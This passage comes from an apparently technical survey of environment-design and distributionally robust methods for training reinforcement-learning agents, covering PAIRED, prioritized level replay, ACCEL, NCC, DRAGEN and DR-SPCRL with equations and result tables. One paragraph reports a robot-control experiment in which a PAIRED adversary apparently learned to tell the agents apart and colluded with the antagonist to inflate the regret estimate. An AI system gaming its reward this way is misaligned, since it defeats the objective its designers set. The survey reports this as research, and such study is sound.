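$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(\lambda)=\max_{i\le k}U^A_i-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}U^P_i.$$

Suppose both agents earn 0, 0, 0.8 and 0 in four attempts at the hard maze. The estimate is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although neither agent is better than the other. Taking the maximum makes use of the fact that a single success proves the maze solvable. In the unsolvable maze, all eight returns are zero, and so is the estimate.

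The reward for reaching the goal also shrinks with the time taken. An agent that needs M of the T steps allowed earns 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that solves one maze in 25 steps and another in 100 earns 0.91 and 0.64. If the protagonist solves neither, the generator earns more from the first maze. It therefore favors the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. When the protagonist learns to solve it, the generator has to build a harder one to keep earning reward, so a curriculum develops without any built-in measure of difficulty.

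### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium among the three networks in which the antagonist and the generator cannot raise the estimated regret even by changing their strategies together.

The proof treats the antagonist and the generator as one player, whose gain equals the protagonist's loss. This combined player does best by choosing the level with the highest true regret and having the antagonist play it perfectly. The estimated regret then equals the true regret, and the protagonist's best reply is the minimax regret policy. Under the conditions on rewards given earlier, that policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

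The condition about changing together is essential. Suppose both agents solve easy mazes perfectly and fail in all hard ones, and the generator builds only easy mazes. The antagonist can't improve in the mazes it gets, and the generator gains nothing by switching to hard ones, because both agents would fail there. No network can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the protagonist still has high regret in every hard maze. Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak.

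Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by replacing it with whichever agent in a population was currently doing best, but the resulting agents did worse than those trained by ordinary PAIRED. They suspect that a changing antagonist can no longer coordinate with the generator, and the proof requires that coordination.

Coordination between the adversary and the antagonist can also defeat the purpose of the method. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a failed attempt by Dennis and colleagues to use PAIRED on a robot control task in which the adversary could disturb a joint during the episode. The adversary apparently learned to tell the two agents apart. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which raised the estimated regret without creating a useful challenge. The researchers never fully established how it identified the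 agents, but the two may have moved differently enough for it to distinguish them. In the published hopper experiment, the adversary observed only the time step and both agents received the same torques, which rules out this kind of collusion.

### The first maze results and a stronger baseline

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents in hand-designed mazes that were not part of training. They ran each training method five times and gave every trained agent ten attempts at each maze. In a spiral labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts and minimax agents in 10%, while agents trained by domain randomization never did. In a maze full of dead ends, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. The methods differed much less in open rooms with scattered obstacles.

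PAIRED kept its advantage over minimax in later work, but not its advantage over domain randomization. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the random mazes in this comparison had a budget of only 25 obstacles. When they gave both methods 50, domain randomization did better than PAIRED, because random mazes with that many obstacles are complex enough to train a robust agent. The weak baseline had made PAIRED look better by comparison, much as a weak baseline had done for group DRO on Waterbirds.

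The results also depend on how the generator builds a maze. Dennis and colleagues tried one that went through the grid tile by tile and decided what to put on each. The longest paths that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps with this generator, compared with about 15 with the usual design. The researchers suspect that, before training, the tile-by-tile generator produced mostly impossible mazes. Such mazes all have zero regret, so they give the generator no signal about how to build better ones.

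### Replaying the hardest random levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) does without a generator network and an antagonist. It draws levels at random, stores those with the highest scores in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. *PACE* (2026), a recent paper on environment design, still presents PLR as the answer to the inefficiency of training an antagonist. Jiang and colleagues changed the score to an estimate of regret and altered one step of the training. They called the result robust PLR:

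1. With probability one half, draw a new random level. Let the agent attempt it and estimate the regret, but don't train on the attempt.
2. Otherwise, draw a level from the buffer, train the agent on it and update its estimated regret.
3. If the buffer is full, add a new level only if its regret is higher than that of the stored level that is least likely to be replayed, and discard the stored level.

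In the maze experiments, the estimated regret is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level minus the return it now expects. The agent's best past return replaces the antagonist's return, so this crude estimate requires no second agent.

Estimates in the buffer go out of date as the agent learns, so PLR also favors levels that it hasn't replayed recently. The probability of replaying a level is

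$$P=(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}}+\rho\,P_{\text{stale}},$$

where the first distribution increases with estimated regret and the second with the time since the last replay. Suppose that three levels have score probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and staleness probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. With ρ = 0.3, the value used for mazes, the agent replays them with probabilities of 45%, 27% and 28%. The buffer is therefore a milder adversary than the one in the definition of minimax regret, which would replay only the first level.

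Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on mazes with up to 25 obstacles and on a car-racing game. They trained the cars on randomly shaped or generated tracks and tested them on 20 tracks modeled on Formula One circuits, where completing a lap earns 1,000 points minus a small time penalty. The table gives average returns on eight test mazes, where 1 is nearly perfect, and on the racing tracks.

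| Method | Test mazes | Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.0 | – |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Random search with a good filter worked better than a network trained to design levels. Both versions of PLR did better after 250 million training steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. The robust PLR agent learned to roughly follow the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in many mazes it had never seen. Adding a replay buffer to PAIRED helped considerably, but not enough to beat domain randomization.

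### Why training on fewer levels helped

Robust PLR trains only on replayed levels, while ordinary PLR also trains on the new random ones. With a replay probability of one half, robust PLR therefore learns from only half of the agent's experience. It still scored 126 points more than ordinary PLR on the racing tracks. In the mazes, its average rose to 0.7 when Jiang and colleagues ran it long enough to make as many updates as ordinary PLR.

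They had predicted the improvement from theory. An agent trained by ordinary PLR faces two opponents, one that selects levels for high regret and one that selects them at random. The random opponent brings back the average-case objective of domain randomization. If a fraction p of the training uses selected levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium

$$\text{worst-case regret}\ \le\ \text{lowest achievable worst-case regret}+2(1-p).$$

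The last term equals 1 at p = 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing there. The term falls to 0.2 at p = 0.9 and to zero without training on random levels.

The loss of robustness can be real and not just a weakness of the bound. In one of their constructions, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, but with p = 0.5 an equilibrium policy can have a regret of almost 0.75. That policy gets a higher return on the many ordinary levels and a lower return on two special ones. It loses its advantage if the random half of the training is removed.

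The result describes equilibria, and Jiang and colleagues have no proof that robust PLR reaches one. It is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the improvement in the experiments.

### Editing levels instead of drawing new ones

PLR can only find levels that the random generator produces. In a large maze, almost all random arrangements may be too easy or impossible, and the search becomes less productive as the agent improves. Parker-Holder and colleagues address this with ACCEL, which adds an editing step to robust PLR. After the agent trains on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The agent then attempts the edited level without training on it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

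The method relies on similar levels having similar regret. One difficult maze can then lead to many others. In one example from Parker-Holder and colleagues, three descendants of the same maze begin with nearly the same view but require different routes. Every edit is small, like the shifts that some forms of DRO allow, but the changes accumulate over many generations. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with many more walls and longer solutions than PLR did.

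Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents in mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than any in training. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them and robust PLR agents 25%, while all the other methods failed. With the two-legged walker, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as robust PLR. But on a separate set of extremely difficult terrains, it succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR.

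Editing explains only part of the improvement. ACCEL also starts with the simplest levels, while PLR starts with random ones. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the two changes separately, editing helped in both settings, but starting simple mattered more for the walker. This advantage depends on the designer knowing what a simple level looks like. An empty room is an obvious choice for a maze, but they note that in a game of hide-and-seek, levels that are easy for the agent may need a more complex design.

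Later work continued to use both methods. In 2025, for example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used robust PLR and ACCEL to train agents by minimax regret.

### Repairing the learned generator

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, investigated why PAIRED had performed so badly. The generator is itself hard to train because it makes dozens of decisions before it receives a single reward, and that reward depends on two agents that keep changing. In the maze experiments, the generator soon settled on a narrow range of designs, and when the number of obstacles could vary, its mazes became emptier during training.

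On the racing tracks, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early in training and never caught up. The generator could earn reward with very simple tracks, because the antagonist drove them well and the protagonist did not. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive around a simple circular track. Maximizing regret had correctly produced an easy track that the protagonist failed, but the protagonist did not learn from it. The equilibrium argument assumes that each player finds its best reply, and the protagonist did not.

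Mediratta and colleagues made two main changes. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator and the agents for varying their choices. They also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which by construction has already solved the levels that the protagonist fails. The weaker equilibrium guarantee rests on similar reasoning, since it relies on the fact that the protagonist can always copy the antagonist. The imitation term helps the protagonist learn to do so.

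The table shows the average success rates in 12 test mazes after training with 25 obstacles:

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24 |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45 |
| PAIRED with both | 59 |
| Robust PLR | 64 |

Imitation didn't help in these mazes without the entropy bonus, perhaps because the antagonist had also seen too narrow a range of mazes to be worth copying. On the racing tracks, combining imitation with the entropy bonus beat robust PLR. The best version there had both agents imitate each other, whereas one-way imitation worked better in these mazes. In mazes with up to 60 obstacles, the entropy bonus worked best alone. These changes made PAIRED competitive again, but which of them to use on a new task remains unclear.

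Another of their experiments suggests the generator was not the only problem. They replaced it with ACCEL's random edits but kept the difference between the two agents' returns as the score. ACCEL, with its own score, did much better on three validation mazes. Both versions searched for levels in the same way, so the antagonist's returns seem to have been a poor guide to which levels were worth keeping.

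More recent work changes when the generator receives its reward. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that a generator that built each whole maze in advance did substantially worse than every other method they tested, including domain randomization. Their alternative, DEGen, builds each part of the maze only when it comes into the agent's view, so the generator receives rewards throughout the episode. DEGen matched the replay methods in ordinary mazes of 13 × 13 tiles. It clearly beat them in 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes that could contain a locked door and a key, where random search rarely finds a maze that requires the key. Training DEGen took about four times as long.

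### Unsolvable or merely unsolved

Mead and colleagues also had to deal with unsolvable levels. Their regret estimate relies on the agent's predictions of its return, which can be too high in a maze with no solution. They therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

This rule has the same problem as discarding high-loss examples in DORO. A level that no agent can solve and one that this agent hasn't solved yet produce the same returns, so the rule excludes both. PAIRED and the maze version of robust PLR also exclude both, though less explicitly. PAIRED's regret estimate is zero when neither agent succeeds, and robust PLR can't assign high regret to a maze in which the agent's best return is zero. In the three-level example, the hard maze would get no weight if the antagonist failed there every time, and the generator would choose the easy one instead.

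The exclusion may not be permanent, because an agent that improves on other levels may solve the hard one by chance at its next attempt. ACCEL makes this more likely by increasing difficulty in small steps. But if a hard level requires a skill that no easier level teaches, none of these methods prioritizes it.

Robust PLR and ACCEL inherit PAIRED's equilibrium guarantee, but neither they nor the repairs to PAIRED come with a proof that training reaches an equilibrium. The first convergence proofs came with later methods that use optimization algorithms from DRO to choose levels.

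## DRO methods applied directly to environments

NCC (short for nonconvex-concave optimization), which Monette and colleagues introduced in 2025, gave the first convergence proof for environment design by changing what the adversary controls. Its adversary sets a weight for each level in a buffer, just as group DRO has one weight for each group, whereas PAIRED's adversary is a neural network that builds levels. Two robotics methods instead use DRO's ball of distributions around the training data. DRAGEN generates new environments close to the ones it has, and DR-SPCRL enlarges the ball as the agent improves.

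### NCC and group DRO, symbol by symbol

NCC adds an entropy term to the weighted-score objective given earlier, which is the group DRO objective with levels in place of groups when the score is the negative return. With N levels in the buffer, and Δ_N for the set of all nonnegative weights that sum to one, it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{y\in\Delta_N}\ \sum_{\lambda} y_\lambda\, s(\pi,\lambda)+\tau H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_\lambda y_\lambda\log y_\lambda.$$

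The symbols correspond to those of group DRO as follows:

| Group DRO | NCC |
|---|---|
| Model parameters θ | Policy π |
| Group g | Level λ |
| Group weight q_g | Level weight y_λ |
| Group loss R_g(θ) | Score s(π, λ), such as regret or negative return |
| All mixtures of the groups | All mixtures of the buffered levels |
| No counterpart | Entropy term τH(y) |

The entropy H(y) is highest when all the weights are equal, so the extra term rewards the adversary for spreading its weight. The scale also differs, with 4,000 levels in the NCC buffer and only a handful of groups in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

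Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of levels with probabilities y.
2. Estimate the agent's score on every level in the buffer.
3. Change the policy slightly to raise its return on the drawn levels.
4. Raise the weights of high-scoring levels, allowing for the entropy term, and then replace the result with the nearest set of nonnegative weights that sum to one.

### Why PAIRED's generator breaks the minimax argument

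The minimax theorem gives conditions under which a two-player game has the same value whichever player moves first, which guarantees an equilibrium. The payoff must be convex in the minimizing player's choices and concave in the maximizing player's. Dennis and colleagues met these conditions by analyzing a table with a row for every deterministic policy and a column for every level. One player chooses probabilities for the rows and the other for the columns, so the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and therefore both convex and concave.

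Training, however, adjusts the parameters of neural networks rather than those probabilities. If two settings of the generator's parameters both produce mazes with high regret, the setting halfway between them may produce useless ones. The payoff is therefore not concave in the generator's parameters, nor is it convex in the policy's parameters. Monette and colleagues conclude that the table is not a reasonable model of PAIRED, which is unlikely to reach the equilibrium its guarantee requires.

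NCC fixes the adversary's side of the problem by making the expected score linear in the level weights. The minimax theorem still doesn't apply because the policy is a neural network, but the convergence proof doesn't use it.

### What the entropy term buys

Without the entropy term, the adversary's best reply is to put all its weight on the level with the highest score. If two levels tie, any split between them is equally good, and a tiny change in the policy can move the entire weight from one to the other. With the entropy term, there is exactly one best reply:

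$$y^*_\lambda=\frac{\exp\big(s(\pi,\lambda)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{\lambda'}\exp\big(s(\pi,\lambda')/\tau\big)}.$$

Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, derive the same formula for an agent learning a fixed list of tasks. They start from a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the weights and a uniform distribution, which differs from the entropy term only by a constant. They also give three reasons for avoiding collapse onto one task. The worst task keeps changing, which makes training unstable. Training on one task at a time does not guarantee progress on the others. And if the agent rarely attempts a task, its estimated performance on that task becomes unreliable. NCC avoids the last problem by scoring the whole buffer in every round.

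For the three levels of the earlier PAIRED example, the best replies are as follows:

| τ | Easy (regret 0.05) | Hard (regret 0.60) | Unsolvable (regret 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 61.2% | 18.4% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 89.8% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The entropy term gives some weight to the unsolvable level, which regret alone would exclude. This can matter in a large buffer. If one level has a regret of 0.6 and the other 3,999 have none, the best reply gives that level 98% of the weight at τ = 0.05 but only 9% at τ = 0.1.

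If the adversary always plays its best reply, the policy faces a smoothed version of the maximum:

$$\max_{y}\Big\{\sum_\lambda y_\lambda s(\pi,\lambda)+\tau H(y)\Big\}=\tau\log\sum_{\lambda}\exp\big(s(\pi,\lambda)/\tau\big).$$

This value lies between the highest score and the highest score plus τ log N. With 4,000 levels and the τ = 0.05 that Monette and colleagues list for their maze experiments, it can exceed the highest score by as much as 0.41. If regret ranges from 0 to 1, even a perfect solution of the smoothed problem could therefore have a worst-case regret well above the lowest achievable.

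### What the convergence theorem proves

The proof relies on the adversary learning much faster than the agent. The adversary's weights then stay close to the best response, so the agent in effect follows the gradient of the smoothed maximum. That gradient is well defined because the best response is unique.

Monette and colleagues assume a fixed, finite buffer, episodes of limited length and bounded rewards. The policy must be a smooth function of its parameters and give every action at least a minimum probability, and every level must keep a minimum weight. Under these conditions, one of the policies visited during training is nearly stationary, meaning the slope of the smoothed maximum is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε. The bound on the number of rounds includes a term proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance can require up to 16 times as many rounds. The bound also grows without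 limit as τ approaches zero.

Together with the adversary's best reply, such a policy forms an approximate first-order equilibrium, in which neither player can gain much from a small change of strategy. This is weaker than the Nash equilibrium in PAIRED's guarantee, where neither player can gain from any change. A policy that almost never reaches the goal of a hard maze gets almost no gradient from it, so the policy can meet the first-order condition while its regret on that maze is still high. The theorem therefore guarantees that training settles, but it doesn't bound the worst-case regret of the resulting policy.

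### Three benchmarks, and a looser algorithm

Monette and colleagues tested NCC in mazes with 60 walls, in XLand-Minigrid (a varied set of grid-world tasks) and in Craftax, a survival game. They trained each method ten times.

In the mazes, where the true regret could be computed, NCC with regret as its score solved more test levels than earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on the hardest solvable levels, measured with the CVaR test of Rutherford and colleagues. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC did considerably better than earlier methods, but only when its score was learnability, which favors levels the agent solves about half the time. In Craftax, NCC with a generalized form of learnability beat prioritized level replay. A simpler method that used the same score without NCC's learned weights did about as well, so the score probably accounts for most of that gain.

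The proof doesn't cover learnability. The agent tries to maximize its return, which is not the opposite of maximizing learnability, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The tested algorithm departs from the theory in other ways too:

| | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Fixed | New levels replace low-scoring ones in mazes and XLand-Minigrid |
| Score | Regret or negative return | Any |
| Policy update | One plain gradient step | PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an adaptive optimizer |
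| Entropy weight τ | Positive | Zero in the listed XLand-Minigrid settings |

These changes are there because the version that follows the theory performed worse. The learning rates in theory and practice are also far apart. Leaving out constant factors, the theorem sets the policy's learning rate at τ²/ℓ³, where ℓ limits how fast the slope of the objective can change and is at least τN. With τ = 0.05 and N = 4,000 levels, ℓ is at least 200, so the rate would be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the maze experiments used 0.001. An agent trained at the theorem's rate would hardly learn, although the comparison is rough because an adaptive optimizer rescales its steps.

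The version that produced the clearest improvement, in XLand-Minigrid, therefore had no convergence guarantee. The maze experiments are better evidence for the DRO formulation because they used regret and a positive entropy weight, although the buffer still changed during training.

Corrado and colleagues' method, DRATS, is closer to group DRO. It updates the task weights with the same exponential rule and scores each task by how far the agent's return falls short of a target. The target is normally the best return so far, but until the agent succeeds about half the time, DRATS can use the highest possible return instead. An unsolved task then keeps a high score, whereas robust PLR and PAIRED would score it zero. This suits a list of tasks that the designer knows are solvable, but with a buffer of random mazes, the agent would keep training on the impossible ones indefinitely. On benchmarks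 of 10 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, DRATS needed less training data than other curriculum methods and did better on the worst task.

### DRAGEN: moving the environments themselves

NCC can only reweight levels it already has. Robots often work in environments that a few parameters can't describe, such as a kitchen and all the objects in it, and the designer may have only a few hundred examples. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) lets the adversary alter these examples within a limit set by the Wasserstein distance.

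The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{H}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim H}\big[d(x,y)\big].$$

Here H is a plan that specifies how much probability moves from each point in P to each point in Q, and d is the distance between the two points. Suppose three sets of objects have lengths spread evenly over 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 meters. The Wasserstein distance from the first set to the second is 1, because the lengths must increase by one meter on average, and the distance from the first to the third is 2. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases because the ranges don't overlap. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a dataset contains only reweighted versions of that dataset, while a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with new examples near the old ones.

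The method needs a sensible measure of distance between environments, such as two mugs. Ren and Majumdar train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses each environment into a short list of numbers and the decoder rebuilds the environment from that list. They measure distance between the lists because small changes to raw pixels rarely correspond to realistic changes in a scene. A third network predicts the current policy's cost from the list. Ren and Majumdar limit how steeply its predictions can change, so environments with very different predicted costs can't be close together.

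Searching the whole ball is intractable, so the method replaces the limit on distance with a price c per unit. For M environments with lists z₁ to z_M, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \sup_{z}\Big\{\tilde C(z;\pi)-c\,d(z,z_i)\Big\},$$

where C̃ is the predicted cost. The adversary changes an environment only as long as the added cost to the policy exceeds the price. After training a first policy on the original data, DRAGEN repeats four steps:

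1. Run the policy in every environment and record its cost.
2. Retrain the autoencoder and the cost predictor.
3. Pick some environments at random, shift their lists in the direction that raises the predicted cost, and decode the results into new environments.
4. Add these to the dataset and continue training the policy on all of it.

In practice, the search stops when the predicted cost has risen by a set fraction of its range, so the designer never chooses a radius. The new environments become starting points for later rounds, so they can drift much farther from the original data than one fixed ball would allow, similar to how ACCEL's small edits accumulate. In one experiment, 30 rounds of 64 new images could add as many as 1,920 images to the original 200.

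### A pendulum, a gripper and adversaries that are too strong

In the first task, a camera on a pendulum faces a backdrop, and the policy has to swing the pendulum up and balance it using only the camera's images. Ren and Majumdar trained on backdrops with an elliptical landmark and then changed the landmark's position or size. The table gives the normalized reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Training backdrops | Closer to center | Farther out | Smaller | Larger |
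|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added images | 0.892 | 0.359 | 0.517 | 0.714 | 0.669 |
| Added pixel noise | 0.892 | 0.357 | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| DRAGEN | 0.858 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.761 | 0.740 |

DRAGEN scored 0.034 lower on the training backdrops and 0.047 to 0.073 higher on the changed ones than training with no added images. The early generated images varied in color and in the position and size of the landmark. Once the policy had learned to ignore color, changing color no longer raised the predicted cost, and the later images varied only in position and size.

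A second version used handwritten digits as backdrops, with test digits from a different dataset. DRAGEN did best on five of the seven digits and about as well as the best alternative on the other two. Changing the lists at random instead of searching for high cost lowered the score on every digit, as did removing the limit on the cost predictor's steepness.

The size of the adversary's changes mattered even more. With the digit 6, the reward was 0.842 when each new image raised the predicted cost by 20% of its range. At 50%, it was 0.514, below the 0.733 for adding no images. Ren and Majumdar report that training became highly unstable because the generated environments were too difficult. DRAGEN scores environments by raw cost, as the minimax adversary does, so only the limit on each change stops it from generating unsolvable ones.

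In the other task, a robot arm picks up objects. Whether a grasp succeeded was too crude a measure to guide the search, so the cost predictor learned the lowest friction at which the policy could lift the object. Policies trained in simulation then controlled a real arm on 40 everyday objects. Three DRAGEN policies each lifted 38 or 39 of them, compared with 36 for domain randomization with randomly assembled shapes and 33 or 34 for training on the original objects alone. Every method failed on a wooden cube nearly as wide as the gripper. DRAGEN also had the highest reward on the training objects, so in this task its robustness did not measurably reduce performance on them.

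### DR-SPCRL: a set that grows with the agent

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, apply DRO to what happens after each action. A simulator gives the probabilities of the next state, and the adversary may replace them with any distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from them is at most ρ. If V is the value of the next state, the worst case has a dual form with one unknown, β:

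$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\rho\Big\}.$$

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 1. Its ordinary value is 0.5. At ρ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state to 72%, which lowers the value to 0.28. When ρ is about 0.69 or higher, it can make the bad state certain. The experiments aim for ρ = 1, where the adversary can make any outcome certain if its original probability is at least 37%.

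The best β measures how much value the agent would lose, per unit, if the set grew slightly. DR-SPCRL uses it to schedule the radius:

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+\eta\Big[2\kappa\,(\rho_{\text{target}}-\rho_t)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta\Big].$$

The first term pulls the radius toward its target, with a strength κ that the designer chooses. The second slows the radius's growth while the agent still loses a lot from added uncertainty. Here β̄ is the average β over recent experience, γ is the discount on later rewards, and η is a step size. With a target of 1, κ = 0.5, γ = 0.99, β̄ = 0.005 and η = 0.1, a radius of 0.2 grows to 0.2305. If β̄ stayed the same, growth would stop near 0.505, about half the target. The theory of Satheesh and colleagues includes this shortfall. It shrinks if the designer increases κ or if β̄ falls as the agent becomes more robust.

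They trained four simulated robots with three learning algorithms and tested them with random actions, noisy sensors and altered physics. The table gives average returns for PPO when the physics parameters varied by up to 10% and up to 50%. The "full radius" agents trained at ρ = 1 throughout, while the radius for the "steady growth" agents rose at a constant rate from 0 to 1.

| Robot | Physics change | Plain PPO | Full radius | Steady growth | DR-SPCRL |
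|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 1,167 | 2,339 |
| | 50% | 386 | 478 | 134 | 935 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 896 | 2,015 |
| | 50% | 611 | 293 | 512 | 636 |
| Humanoid | 10% | 133 | 132 | 147 | 216 |
| | 50% | 127 | 128 | 137 | 215 |
| Hopper | 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 894 | 1,280 |
| | 50% | 416 | 267 | 413 | 474 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, a large fixed uncertainty set did worse than plain PPO under both mild and severe changes, so it reduced ordinary performance without the expected gain in robustness. DR-SPCRL did better than plain PPO under both kinds of change on every robot, so its adaptive schedule showed no trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness in these results. It ranked first or second in 154 of the 180 combinations of robot, algorithm and disturbance, and its average return was 24.1% above that of the next best method. The exceptions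 include Hopper trained with the algorithm DDPG, where drawing the radius at random worked better under altered physics. Each result rests on only five training runs, and some of the differences are within the margin of error.

The experiments support the schedule as a training technique more than they support its interpretation as protection against a worst-case simulator. No distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball can give probability to a next state that the simulator rules out. Satheesh and colleagues describe the ordinary dynamics of their robots as deterministic, which leaves one possible next state, so the exact uncertainty set contains only the original simulator, whatever the radius. The dual formula then reduces to V − βρ, which is highest as β approaches zero. If the network's estimate of β stays above zero, the formula subtracts a penalty that the worst-case problem doesn't require.

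### What each uncertainty set leaves out

| | NCC | DRAGEN | DR-SPCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's choice | Weights on buffered levels | Altered copies of known environments | Probabilities of the next state |
| Center of the set | None; every mixture counts | Collected environments | One simulator |
| Can it add something new? | Only when the buffer changes | Yes, if the decoder can produce it | No |
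| Protection against hopeless cases | Regret, when used as the score | Limit on each change | Slow growth of the radius |

Each method can miss important cases that its generator, decoder or simulator doesn't produce. NCC can't prepare an agent for mazes with a locked door and key if the random generator never adds one to the buffer. DRAGEN can't produce a handle shape that its decoder hasn't learned to generate. DR-SPCRL can make a known slip more likely, but it can't introduce a kind of slip that the simulator excludes. A wider range of starting levels, objects or simulated disturbances would help in these cases, but a stronger adversary would not.

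If the learner finds the best policy for each uncertainty set, enlarging the set can only improve the guarantee, though it makes the policy more cautious. But policies trained against the strongest DRAGEN adversary, and the full-radius agents on Walker2d and Hopper, did worse than ordinarily trained ones even in disturbed environments, which suggests that the learner failed to find a good policy at all. A set that would suit a trained agent can therefore be too large for one early in training.

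## When the score misleads the adversary

Even with a suitable set of levels, an adversary can concentrate on the wrong ones if its score is misleading. Scoring levels by regret avoids one such mistake, because unsolvable levels have zero regret. But training cannot remove all regret, its usual estimates favor levels the agent already solves, and concentrating on hard levels can teach an agent the wrong odds for chance events.

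### Regret that training cannot remove

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes an adversary that can choose between ordinary mazes and T-mazes. In a T-maze, the agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right without seeing which side the goal is on. It receives a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. In an ordinary maze, it receives 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

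If the agent turns left with probability p, its expected return is 2p − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2p when it is on the right. The best possible return is 1 in both cases, so the regrets are 2(1 − p) and 2p. At least one of them is always 1 or more, and guessing at random (p = 0.5) makes both exactly 1. The table shows the regret of two agents that guess in this way:

| Level | Agent that can't solve mazes | Agent that solves every maze |
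|---|---|---|
| T-maze, goal on the left | 1 | 1 |
| T-maze, goal on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary maze | 0.9 | 0 |

Both agents have a worst-case regret of 1, so minimax regret ranks them equally. The adversary does best by alternating between the two T-mazes and never choosing an ordinary maze, so the first agent never gets the practice it needs to match the second. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. An entropy bonus for the adversary would bring back some ordinary mazes, but the agent would still spend much of its training on guesses that it can't improve.

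This happens because regret compares the agent with the best policy for each individual level. When the goal is on the left, that policy turns left, so it in effect uses information hidden from the agent.

The same problem occurs in supervised learning. Subtracting the best achievable loss normally keeps the adversary away from noisy groups, but only if the noise stays within a group. In the earlier example of a constant and a fair coin, the coin was a single distribution with a best achievable loss of 0.25, so an estimate of 0.5 had no regret on it. If heads and tails were separate distributions, each would have a best achievable loss of zero, and an estimate of 0.5 would have a regret of 0.25 on both. No other estimate has a lower worst-case regret, so minimizing it gives 0.5 and ignores the constant, just as DRO on the raw loss does.

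The two T-mazes split a coin flip into separate levels in the same way. DRO over individual examples splits the data as far as possible. A flexible model can fit any single example perfectly, so subtracting the best loss on each example would change nothing.

### Refining the policy on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which keeps minimax regret and continues in rounds from where it stops. A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode.

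1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behavior in every history that can occur on those levels.
3. Take those levels away from the adversary and solve the minimax regret game on the rest, changing the policy only in other histories.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

In the example, the first round fixes the agent's policy on the T-mazes, and in the second the adversary can choose only ordinary mazes. These look different from T-mazes, so the agent can learn them without changing how it guesses. Beukman and colleagues prove that the overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum, and that a new round never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels, because the agent can always keep its previous policy. But the agent may not reach the lowest possible regret on those levels. If an ordinary maze begins with the same view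 as a T-maze, the agent has to start it the way the first round fixed for the T-maze.

The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates the rounds with a series of level buffers. It runs robust PLR on each buffer for a fixed time and rejects levels that the agent couldn't distinguish from those in earlier buffers. The experiments used exact regret as the score, so estimation errors can't explain the results.

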